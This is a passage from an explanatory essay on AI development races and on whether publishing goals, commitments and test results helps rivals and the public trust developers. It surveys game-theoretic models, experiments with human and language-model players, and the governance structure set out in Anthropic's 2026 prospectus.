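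**Staff who are free to speak.** Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test. They can warn the board or the public, and they can resign, which hurts a company that struggles to replace them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes that this check works only if employees know what the rest of the organisation is doing, feel able to raise concerns and have managers who listen. A company can undermine this check by dividing projects so that few people see the whole, or by making departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it.

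A developer could deposit money with a third party that pays it out to others if the developer breaks its promise. The third party enforces the promise, so the developer must not control it, and the terms must define a breach precisely enough to prevent years of dispute. The deposit must also be large compared with the prize. By the calculation at the start of this section, a $1 billion deposit would do little to deter a company competing for $500 billion.

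**Reputation.** Customers, recruits, investors and other developers can punish a broken promise by dealing with someone else, but only if they notice it. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that most people encounter AI inside other services, often without knowing, rather than choosing it as they would a gadget in a shop. Their distrust therefore doesn't reduce the developer's sales.

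Reputation also becomes a weaker reason to keep a promise as a race nears its end. A breach that gains a company 50 units at once and loses it 10 a year in goodwill is a bad bargain if the company expects to compete for ten more years, but a good one if it expects the race to end in two. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* similarly argues that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single encounter, giving developers less reason to cooperate.

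These arrangements work better together because the expected penalty depends on both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. Auditors and staff mainly raise the chance of detection, while lawsuits and deposits mainly raise the penalty. In the example with two types of developer, a penalty of 50 is enough when investigators catch half of all breaches. If the company silences its staff and the chance of detection falls to 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 200 to have the same effect.

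### What rivals need besides trust

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, whose three authors worked at OpenAI, sets out when it is rational for a developer to maintain its safety work. Let *a* be its payoff if both developers maintain safety, *b* if only it does, *c* if only its rival does, and *d* if neither does. If it believes its rival will maintain safety with probability *p*, it should do the same when

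*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

According to the paper, this inequality implies that developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other (a high *p*), gain a lot when everyone is careful (a high *a*), lose little if they are careful but a rival is not (a high *b*), gain little by exploiting a careful rival (a low *c*), and suffer if everyone is careless (a low *d*).

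With invented payoffs of *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 12 and *d* = 4, trust doesn't affect the developer's decision. Even if it is certain its rival will be careful, it gets 12 by cutting safety and 10 by maintaining it. Suppose that exploiting a careful rival brings a penalty of 4, which reduces *c* to 8. Maintaining safety is then the better choice if *p* is above two-thirds. A credible statement that raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 would change the developer's decision, but only because of the penalty.

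This seriously limits the trust claim. Disclosure can help rivals cooperate when their incentives already make cooperation worthwhile, but it can't replace those incentives. Some published commitments could also improve the incentives. If a developer really would help a careful competitor that was about to succeed, as OpenAI's Charter promises, the competitor would lose less by being careful.

The paper also recommends that rivals become more open in small steps, so that each risks little at any step and can stop if the other doesn't respond. Trust can grow this way, but it can also break down, because a developer that visibly trusts its rival less gives the rival reason to trust it less too.

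The experience of two older industries suggests how much sanctions matter. American chemical companies set up a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. The paper suggests that this may be because the institute has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which monitors the programme and can impose meaningful penalties. Another possible reason is that one reactor accident threatens every operator's business, which gives nuclear companies more cause to care about one another's conduct. AI developers are currently only partly in that position.

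### A model of voluntary safety commitments

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) asked whether voluntary promises can work better than punishing all unsafe conduct. They extended the two-team game described earlier, keeping its income, costs, speeds and prize, with a race of about 100 rounds.

Before the race, each team can offer to commit to safe work, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. There are five strategies:

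| Strategy | Offers to commit | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionally safe | Yes | Works safely under an agreement and unsafely without one |
| Punisher | Yes | Does the same, and also punishes a partner that breaks the agreement |
| Cheat | Yes | Works unsafely anyway |
| Open risk-taker | No | Works unsafely |
| Always safe | No | Works safely |

A team that breaks an agreement loses speed, falling in the main case from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe team. The punisher slows down too, from 1 to 0.7 if punishing takes little effort and to a complete stop if it takes a lot. In another version, an outside institution imposes the penalty, and neither team gives up speed to enforce it. Teams that never made a commitment face no penalty in either version. The model has 100 players, who tend to copy strategies that earn more.

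The results depend on the risk of a setback that wipes out an unsafe team's gains. Two safe teams earn 51 each per round. Two unsafe teams earn 77 each before setbacks, or on average about 62 after them if the risk is 20 per cent and 31 if it is 60 per cent. The teams are therefore better off if both are unsafe when the risk is 20 per cent, and if both are safe when it is 60 per cent. Even at 60 per cent, though, each is still tempted to cut safety while its rival doesn't.

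Commitments leave everyone better off than punishment does in two situations. The first is when the risk is below about a third and punishment harms the punisher little but the target a lot. Punishing all unsafe work then suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited the teams, whereas under commitments, open risk-takers escape punishment because they promised nothing. The second is when the risk is moderately higher and punishment does more harm to the punisher. Commitments then reduce unsafe work, because punishers work safely with partners that commit but take risks against those that refuse, so an open risk-taker can't exploit their caution. Once the risk is above roughly 78 per cent, safe work prevails without commitments or punishment.

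Han and colleagues again count only the competing teams' earnings, so the low-risk result is a weak argument for leaving non-signers alone when a failure could harm the public.

In the model, cheats survive by signing agreements and breaking them when punishment is too inefficient. The model also assumes that a partner can see a breach and respond to it. A charter published by one company lacks two things that make such a commitment work: a partner who agreed to the same terms and an agreed penalty. Companies could add both through a contract, as Han et al. suggest, but competitors that exchange sensitive plans may violate antitrust law.

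### Claims that outsiders can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* reports that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by 2020, but argues that outsiders could seldom tell whether a company was following them. It compares this with air travel, where passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technology that keep flying safe, and a manufacturer's publicity about safety would be a poor substitute.

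*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposes that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. Its examples range from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a general promise to act in line with society's interests. An auditor could check the data usage claim against records, but would struggle to say what counted as breaking the general promise.

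The report describes a method from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries that breaks a broad claim into parts. An engineer states the claim, argues for it and attaches the evidence the argument depends on. A developer could do the same for its governance. If it claimed that its independent directors could stop a release, it might argue that they have the legal power, see test results in time and can't lose their seats for using that power. The evidence would include the company's bylaws and dated records of what the directors received. A critic could then attack a specific weak point, such as results that arrived after the launch.

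Its ten recommendations cover institutions, software and hardware:

| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Study how to run and fund outside audits; have teams attack a developer's own systems to find flaws; pay outsiders who find bias or safety problems; share information about incidents |
| Software | Develop standards for records that let investigators trace failures; support research into how AI systems reach their outputs; share tools that protect private data |
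| Hardware | Build security features into AI chips; measure precisely how much computing power a project uses; fund computing power for academics |

Measuring how a company uses its computing power could let auditors check one kind of published goal. If the company promised to devote a fixed share of that power to safety research, an auditor with reliable measurements could establish whether it had.

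Developers and public bodies have since tried several of these ideas. In 2020 Partnership on AI, a membership organisation of companies and non-profits, launched a public database of AI incidents that draws largely on press reports. In 2021 Twitter paid outsiders for finding biases in a program that cropped users' photographs. OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 before its release in 2023. In 2024 government institutes in the United States and Britain tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and the US National Science Foundation started a pilot programme to give researchers computing power.

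Most of these trials examined AI systems. They could support or undermine a developer's claims about its safety work, but they would not show a rival whether the developer's board could overrule its chief executive. This gap exists because the original proposals concentrate on safety, security, fairness and privacy. They pay much less attention to goals and lines of control, which Bostrom's argument depends on.

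International agreements are a useful comparison because no higher authority can compel states to comply, just as none can compel rival developers in different countries. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* finds that arms control works best when the line between permitted and prohibited weapons is clear, states can check on one another, and only a few of them need to agree. A small group of frontier developers meets the last condition fairly well, but promises to be "responsible" or "safety-conscious" are too vague to set a clear line between permitted and prohibited conduct.

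### O'Neill's objection

In *Trust and Transparency*, her fourth Reith Lecture for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that transparency can improve trust but can also add to the ways people deceive the public. People who know their writing will become public may choose their words to avoid trouble, as when employers write bland, uninformative references. Publication ends secrecy, but deception is the main threat to trust, and a company can deceive people with a long, carefully worded public document.

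O'Neill considers trust important. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), a set of excerpts from the lectures, she retells Confucius's advice that a ruler who can't keep all three of weapons, food and trust should give up trust last. She argues that people should trust those who are trustworthy, and more disclosure doesn't make a developer more trustworthy.

The example with two types of developer shows why her objection also applies to honest companies. Investigators may wrongly find a careful developer in breach, so its lawyers have reason to replace a precise promise with a vague one. The vague promise is harder to break, but readers learn less from it. Heavier penalties for inaccurate statements could therefore make developers more evasive, unless the rules also specify which questions they must answer.

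The best reply is for developers to give auditors their unedited test results and board records in confidence, then publish the auditors' conclusions. This reduces the pressure to write for a hostile public and leaves the judgement to people able to make it. Knowles and Richards reach a similar position from sociology, arguing that ordinary people can't assess each AI system and shouldn't have to. In their view, public trust depends on whether people can see that a system of rules works. That requires documents that outside auditors can examine and visible penalties for companies that break the rules. Their argument is theoretical, but it explains why publication could matter even if hardly anyone reads what companies publish.

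Anyone who replies this way accepts much of O'Neill's objection, since publication helps only when somebody competent checks the text and somebody else can act on the result. The auditor's honesty also becomes crucial, particularly if the developer pays for the audit. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes that in financial accounting, companies prefer auditors with good reputations, which gives auditors a reason to protect theirs. If the same happened in AI, a developer's choice of auditor could itself become a costly signal, because hiring a strict auditor would be much riskier for a careless company than for a careful one.

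## Experiments on racing behaviour and on trust

Theory shows what a self-interested developer should do when a rival publishes a promise or its test results, but people often behave differently, and experiments can show how. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the kind of race that Han and colleagues had modelled into an online game that pairs of people played for money.

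### The race game

Each player took the role of a company racing a rival for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

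Only the winner could suffer a setback, in which it lost everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

In a race of exactly nine rounds, these rules give the following average earnings. The last column is for the player who chooses Unsafe once.

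| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against an always-Safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At risk levels of 60 or 90 per cent, two players who always choose Safe earn far more than two who always choose Unsafe. But one Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who makes none, and it carries a risk of at most 10 per cent. As in the 2013 race model, any lead wins, so players are tempted to cut safety at every risk level.

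Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions: that players would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict Unsafe choices.

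The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels. The risk level may have mattered so little because players were tempted to make just one Unsafe choice. A player who makes one Unsafe choice in nine faces a risk of about 7 per cent when the maximum is 60 per cent, and only about 10 per cent when the maximum is 90 per cent.

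The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This group differed significantly from the other two in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that accounted for players' sex, age, nationality and appetite for risk. The three groups played at different times over 13 months, and the share of players from South Africa was 69 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of risk.

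### How players reacted to each other

In analyses they had not planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so. In the fullest version of the main regression, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. If the chance of switching were otherwise 50 per cent, this would raise it to about 65 per cent. *Humans Are More Diverse* reanalysed the same data with a different method and ranked the rival's previous choice first among five predictors.

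However, the size of the effect depends on the method. In the researchers' preregistered regression, which allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others, the rival's last choice mattered about half as much and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The player's own last choice was the strongest predictor, and players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were less likely to choose it again. The smaller estimate may understate how much players responded to their rivals. Players were paired at random, so if some pairs settled into Unsafe play, they had probably been reacting to each other in earlier rounds.

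The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each extra step behind. This was barely significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe themselves, by contrast, players who were further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

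The rules also exposed only winners to setbacks, so a player who could no longer catch up risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. Companies don't have this reason to take risks, because an accident could hurt a developer whatever its place in the race.

### What the game implies about visible conduct

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency, monitoring and credible commitments as ways to relieve the pressure to match a rival's unsafe conduct. Their experiment can't test this suggestion, because every player in all three groups could always see the rival's last choice, accumulated risk and position. Without a group that lacked this information, nobody can tell whether having it made the races safer or more dangerous.

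If players tend to copy the conduct they see, making it visible leads them to take more care when their rivals are careful and less when their rivals are careless. Players in this game chose Unsafe more than half the time, so copying would more often have led them to cut safety than to maintain it. Conduct disclosure should therefore help most where most developers are already careful. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar implication for capability disclosure.

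A published statement might have mattered most in the opening round, because players then knew nothing about their rival's conduct. Those who opened with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later, though this link was only marginally significant in the fuller regressions. If a pledge had persuaded more players to open with Safe, the rest of the race might have gone differently. But players published no goals and could make no pledges. They also had no reputation to protect, because each ran a single race against an anonymous rival.

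The game also held enmity fixed, the quantity in the 2013 model that goal disclosure is supposed to change. Losers kept their small earnings from each round but received none of the prize, so a rival's win was worth little more to them than a setback of their own, and enmity was close to 1 for everyone. A version in which some winners had to share the prize, or could promise to, would test Bostrom's pressure claim much more directly.

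Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency and commitment among the features that future experiments should add. A limited search found no AI-race experiment in which people could exchange messages or make pledges.

### Messages and promises

Older experiments do let people talk to each other, usually in social dilemmas. In these games, each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all do so. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation. On average, it raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46).

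If cooperation follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.46 means that the average person who exchanges written messages cooperates more than about 68 per cent of people who don't communicate. For face-to-face discussion, the figure is about 89 per cent. Balliet found no significant difference between talking before a repeated game and talking during it. This is mildly encouraging for charters, which companies often publish years before the most important decisions.

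These results count against the strictest version of the cheap-talk argument. People cooperate more in social dilemmas after talking, even though the talk is usually free and unenforceable. Some people dislike breaking a promise even when nobody will punish them. This reluctance may be weaker in companies, since the executives tempted to break a promise may not be the ones who made it.

In *Institutions and Cooperation*, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024) used six decades of experiments to compare nine features of social dilemmas. Sanctions (rewards and punishments) and communication increased cooperation the most. Cooperation was also higher when players' interests conflicted less, as the race models predict for low enmity. Their larger analysis covered 229,528 participants, so these patterns are much better established than any finding from the race game.

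To judge what a charter could do, we need to know how communication increases cooperation. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) considered three possible reasons: talking might make people feel closer, let them judge how cooperative the other person is, or let them make promises they don't want to break. Face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. The paper attributed about 74 per cent of that increase, or some 41 points, to people judging their partner and acting accordingly, which leaves only about 15 points for everything else, including promises.

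A charter consists mostly of promises and does little to help rivals judge the people behind it. Personal contact, such as the laboratory visits that *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* suggests, would more closely resemble what worked in the experiments.

In at least one experiment, binding promises did not work better than talk. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2010), in *Communication, Commitment, and Deception in Social Dilemmas*, had strangers make public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated two-person prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication did not make play more efficient, and sometimes they made it less efficient. To the researchers' surprise, cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to their actions.

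One possible reason is that a player who has committed to cooperate can no longer retaliate against a partner who doesn't, and the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation in a repeated game. The two-sided agreements in Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments avoid this problem. A developer that wants its pledge to influence rivals might therefore do better to make the pledge conditional on theirs.

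It is uncertain how far any of this carries over to an AI race. In the race game, two Unsafe players earn more per round than two Safe ones, so cooperation benefits them only at the end, through a lower risk of setback. A player can also win the entire prize by breaking one promise. Communication would have to overcome a stronger temptation there than in a game where a single betrayal gains only a few points.

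### Language models as players

Researchers have also run simulations in which language models play developers. These are cheaper than experiments with people but are poor evidence about how people would behave. *Humans Are More Diverse* had seven models play the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for the human players. People also varied more than any single model did. The study sorted all the play into eleven common patterns, and the human participants showed all of them, whereas Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two.

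Some models may not understand the game they are playing. The study tested comprehension in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time. But it correctly worked out how a choice changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. More capable models might do much better, but a sensible-looking choice doesn't prove that a model understands the game.

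The wording of the prompt can matter more than the rules of the race. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it chose Unsafe in 6 per cent of rounds if the prompt described its company's executive as cautious, and in 63 per cent if it described the executive as a risk-taker. These descriptions were instructions to the model that its rivals did not see, so the comparison does not test the effect of publishing a company's attitude to risk.

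*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) gave language models the roles of developer, regulator and user. Developers and regulators tended to behave worse when users' trust depended on how effective the regulator was than when users trusted them fully. One would expect the opposite if conditional trust gives regulators a reason to do their job. The same result in people would be a problem for the view, held by O'Neill among others, that trust should follow evidence of trustworthiness. No experiment with human players has yet confirmed it, and it may reflect how the models interpret their roles.

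*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate the developer's claims, roughly as outsiders would check a published statement. An experiment with human players would test this set-up much better, particularly if developers could choose what to claim. An experiment that mixes people and AI models is not an easy substitute, since *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes the effect of communication on cooperation between people and AI agents as almost entirely untested.

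### Whether disclosure changes trust in a company

Disclosure might also affect how much customers, employees and investors trust a developer. Researchers could easily test this by showing a developer's principles, governance rules or safety record to one randomly chosen group and nothing to another, then comparing how much each group trusts the company. A limited search of preprints found surveys and literature reviews but no such test of any AI company, though one may exist elsewhere.

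Most research on trust in AI concerns the systems themselves. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 329 papers and classed 53 under explainability, transparency and interpretability, but only five under accountability. Among the themes in papers on building trust, it lists both ethical guidelines and ethics-washing, which means advertising ethical standards that a company doesn't practise. Published principles could therefore raise or lower trust, depending on whether readers think the company is sincere.

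Independent audits may not resolve readers' doubts either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes interviews that Lassiter and Fleischmann held with professional AI auditors in the United States. The researchers concluded that auditors' varied methods, together with gaps in what each side knows, can reduce users' trust in AI systems. Interviews can't show how large this effect is.

A good experiment would need many participants, because reading a web page probably changes trust only slightly. Researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent in the share who trust a company. They should also show some participants the same principles together with proof that the company had broken an earlier promise. If trust rose just as much in that group, O'Neill's worry about deception would apply fully, because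 the company would gain trust by publishing principles whether or not it kept its promises.

### Whether a code of ethics changes engineers' decisions

Published principles could also make development safer by changing what a company's own engineers do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the code and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

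All participants then considered 11 situations drawn from real dilemmas. In each, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any situation, among either students or professionals. For example, 5 of the 49 professionals who saw the code said they would copy work data onto a personal drive to continue working at home, as did 6 of the 56 who didn't.

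This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. With so few participants, the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in a given situation only if the groups differed by roughly 27 percentage points among professionals, or 35 among students. They also corrected for 11 comparisons, which made the difference needed larger still. They measured what people said they would do, and nobody in the imagined company enforced the code. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when participants had a code, but others found no effect.

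The control group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague assurance. This comparison is useful for goal disclosure because, if a detailed code affects staff little more than a general claim to be ethical, longer and more precise principles may do little unless someone enforces them.

Knowing about a scandal did coincide with different decisions. One situation resembled the Volkswagen case, in which software made cars emit less pollution when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written such software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing to (p = 0.013). The researchers didn't choose who knew about the scandal, so those students may already have cared more about ethics. A randomised version could give some AI engineers a company's principles and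 others an account of a real failure, to test whether disclosing conduct influences staff more than disclosing goals.

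## Who supports developers with published goals

If people tend to support developers whose goals they share, developers with widely shared published goals should find it easier to win public trust, staff, customers and funding. Surveys are the weakest evidence for this, because respondents can praise a company without doing anything to support it. Taking a job, signing a contract or buying shares commits time or money, but people also do these things for reasons unrelated to a company's goals.

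### What people say

In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, and almost as many said the same of the US military. Technology companies ranked lower, with Facebook last. Facebook's published mission at the time was to bring the world closer together, but respondents had probably heard more about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Three months before the survey, newspapers had revealed that the consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users.

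For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) put similar questions to 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers placed high trust in scientific and international organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. Their opinions matter more than the public's to the claim that publishing goals wins developers support, because developers compete to hire them. Yet Facebook ran one of the industry's leading AI laboratories at the time, so this distrust didn't stop it from recruiting the researchers it needed.

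Both surveys predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that about six in ten American adults, and more than half of the experts it surveyed, had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Several of the largest developers had published missions, principles and safety policies by then, so either these documents had little effect on public confidence or other events outweighed them.

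A survey question about companies in general can't show whether a developer with attractive goals gets more support than one without. A poll that names companies gives better evidence, provided it also asks what respondents know about each one. Otherwise, a company may score well only because people like its chatbot.

A 2025 computational study of Reddit discussions gives some support for this worry. It found that people cited personal experience more often than anything companies said about themselves as a reason for trusting or distrusting generative AI. Reddit users aren't typical of the public, and many of them were judging products rather than developers. Still, if people judge a developer mainly by using its products, a charter can do little to change their opinion.

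### Where staff go

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers across the technology industry, estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

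The comparison with OpenAI fits the claim about support, since Anthropic has made safety the centre of its public identity. The comparison with DeepMind fits less well, because DeepMind kept almost as many of its recruits as Anthropic did, even though it is a division of Google and no independent trust elects the parent company's directors. Anthropic was also growing fast, and its employees held shares that were rising in value, so retention figures can't show whether they stayed for those reasons or because they supported its focus on safety.

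Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were concerned that it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable systems, resigned in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month.

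These researchers knew OpenAI's Charter well but left because of how they had seen the company work. Their departures show that some researchers care enough about a developer's goals to change jobs. They also suggest that insiders give more weight to a developer's conduct than to what it publishes. Prospective applicants haven't seen that conduct from the inside, so a charter may influence recruitment more than retention.

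Anthropic's founders present commitment to the company's mission as a competitive advantage in attracting talent, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of the company's prospectus. They also warn that competition, senior departures or rapid growth could cause the company to drift from its mission, which would damage the culture they credit for its success. The founders have an interest in describing their company this way, though a false statement in a prospectus is riskier for them than one on a recruitment page.

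### What customers respond to

Anthropic's sales grew very fast in 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic was earning at least $100,000 a year from each of 11,900 customers, up from just over 1,500 customers nine months earlier. It attributes the growth to demand for the Claude models, particularly the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic loosened its published safety policy in February, early in this period, with no visible loss of business.

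Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, although its stated purpose had not changed. Revenue rose 47 per cent from the second quarter, to $16.96 billion. Given first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, it had grown by about 140 per cent in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to several Claude models that people disliked, problems with how another model retained data, and a strong new model from OpenAI. He is one commentator, and a company growing this fast was bound to slow at some point, but all his explanations concern products.

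Many of these customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time, according to *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a sceptical Los Angeles Times column on the prospectus. Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If large buyers cared strongly about a supplier's goals, a change in those goals could affect sales within months. OpenAI, meanwhile, told investors that usage had risen after it cut the price of its cheaper models, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

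The clearest sign that a position on safety can attract users came in late February 2026, when the Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free downloads. Anthropic had refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by ordering its agencies to stop using the company's products. People were reacting both to a refusal that lost Anthropic a customer and to the heavy publicity that followed. Free downloads also bring in far less money than business contracts. The episode is fairly good evidence that some consumers reward a developer for taking a position that loses it business, but it provides little evidence either way on whether they reward a published purpose.

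### What Anthropic told its investors

Investors have had the most detailed information to act on. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026.

Anthropic calls its capital and governance structure "novel". Its common stock has five classes, and Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one is for sale.

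| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on matters that go to stockholders generally | No |
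| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

According to Mowshowitz, Google and Amazon hold Class N shares in Anthropic, and so will a fund that Anthropic has set up for public benefit. These shares carry no ordinary vote, so Google has no such vote on how its competitor behaves, despite its large stake.

Mowshowitz explains that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Pledging shares is expensive, so it is much better evidence of commitment than a survey answer. The proportion of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees who pledge shares would be a useful measure of how far they share its purpose.

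#### How many directors the trust elects

Press accounts differ on whether the trust elects three or four of the seven directors. Anthropic states in the filing that the Class T directors make up a majority of the board, which means at least four seats, and that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove them.

The trust can choose only three of the four Class T directors on its own. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors directly and other shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, who holds the fourth Class T seat, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

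The founders' influence over that committee comes partly through the trust itself. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

Suppose the trustees wanted to delay a new model and the founders wanted to release it. The trust could replace its three directors with people who would vote for delay. The founders, with 50.1 per cent of the votes, could fill another three seats with people who would vote for release. The seventh director would then decide, and neither side could replace that director without the other. If the seventh seat were empty, the vote would be tied. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive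 broke ties before the listing. A vacancy under those rules would therefore have favoured the founders.

The trust is therefore strongest when the founders agree with it or the seventh director is independent-minded. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust can't determine everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as also letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together.

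The trust has five seats. Its chair is the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, and CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* also names former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security expert Richard Fontaine and physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust had elected three directors before the listing. Two of them, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

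#### What the founders control

Each co-founder who stays has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority is enough, four people can decide any matter that goes to stockholders generally. The founders own only about 10 per cent of the company but hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and the sale of new shares can't reduce that voting share. The Los Angeles Times reports that this power will end about three years after the number of remaining co-founders falls below three.

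The same column concludes that shareholders could do "nothing" if management failed. This slightly overstates their weakness, since they can sell their shares, and a few can sue. To sue over the directors' balancing duty, shareholders must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. Anthropic's listing reduced the threshold from more than $20 billion to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. However, shareholders who sue are more likely to complain that the company gave up profit than that it neglected humanity.

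#### What the prospectus warned about

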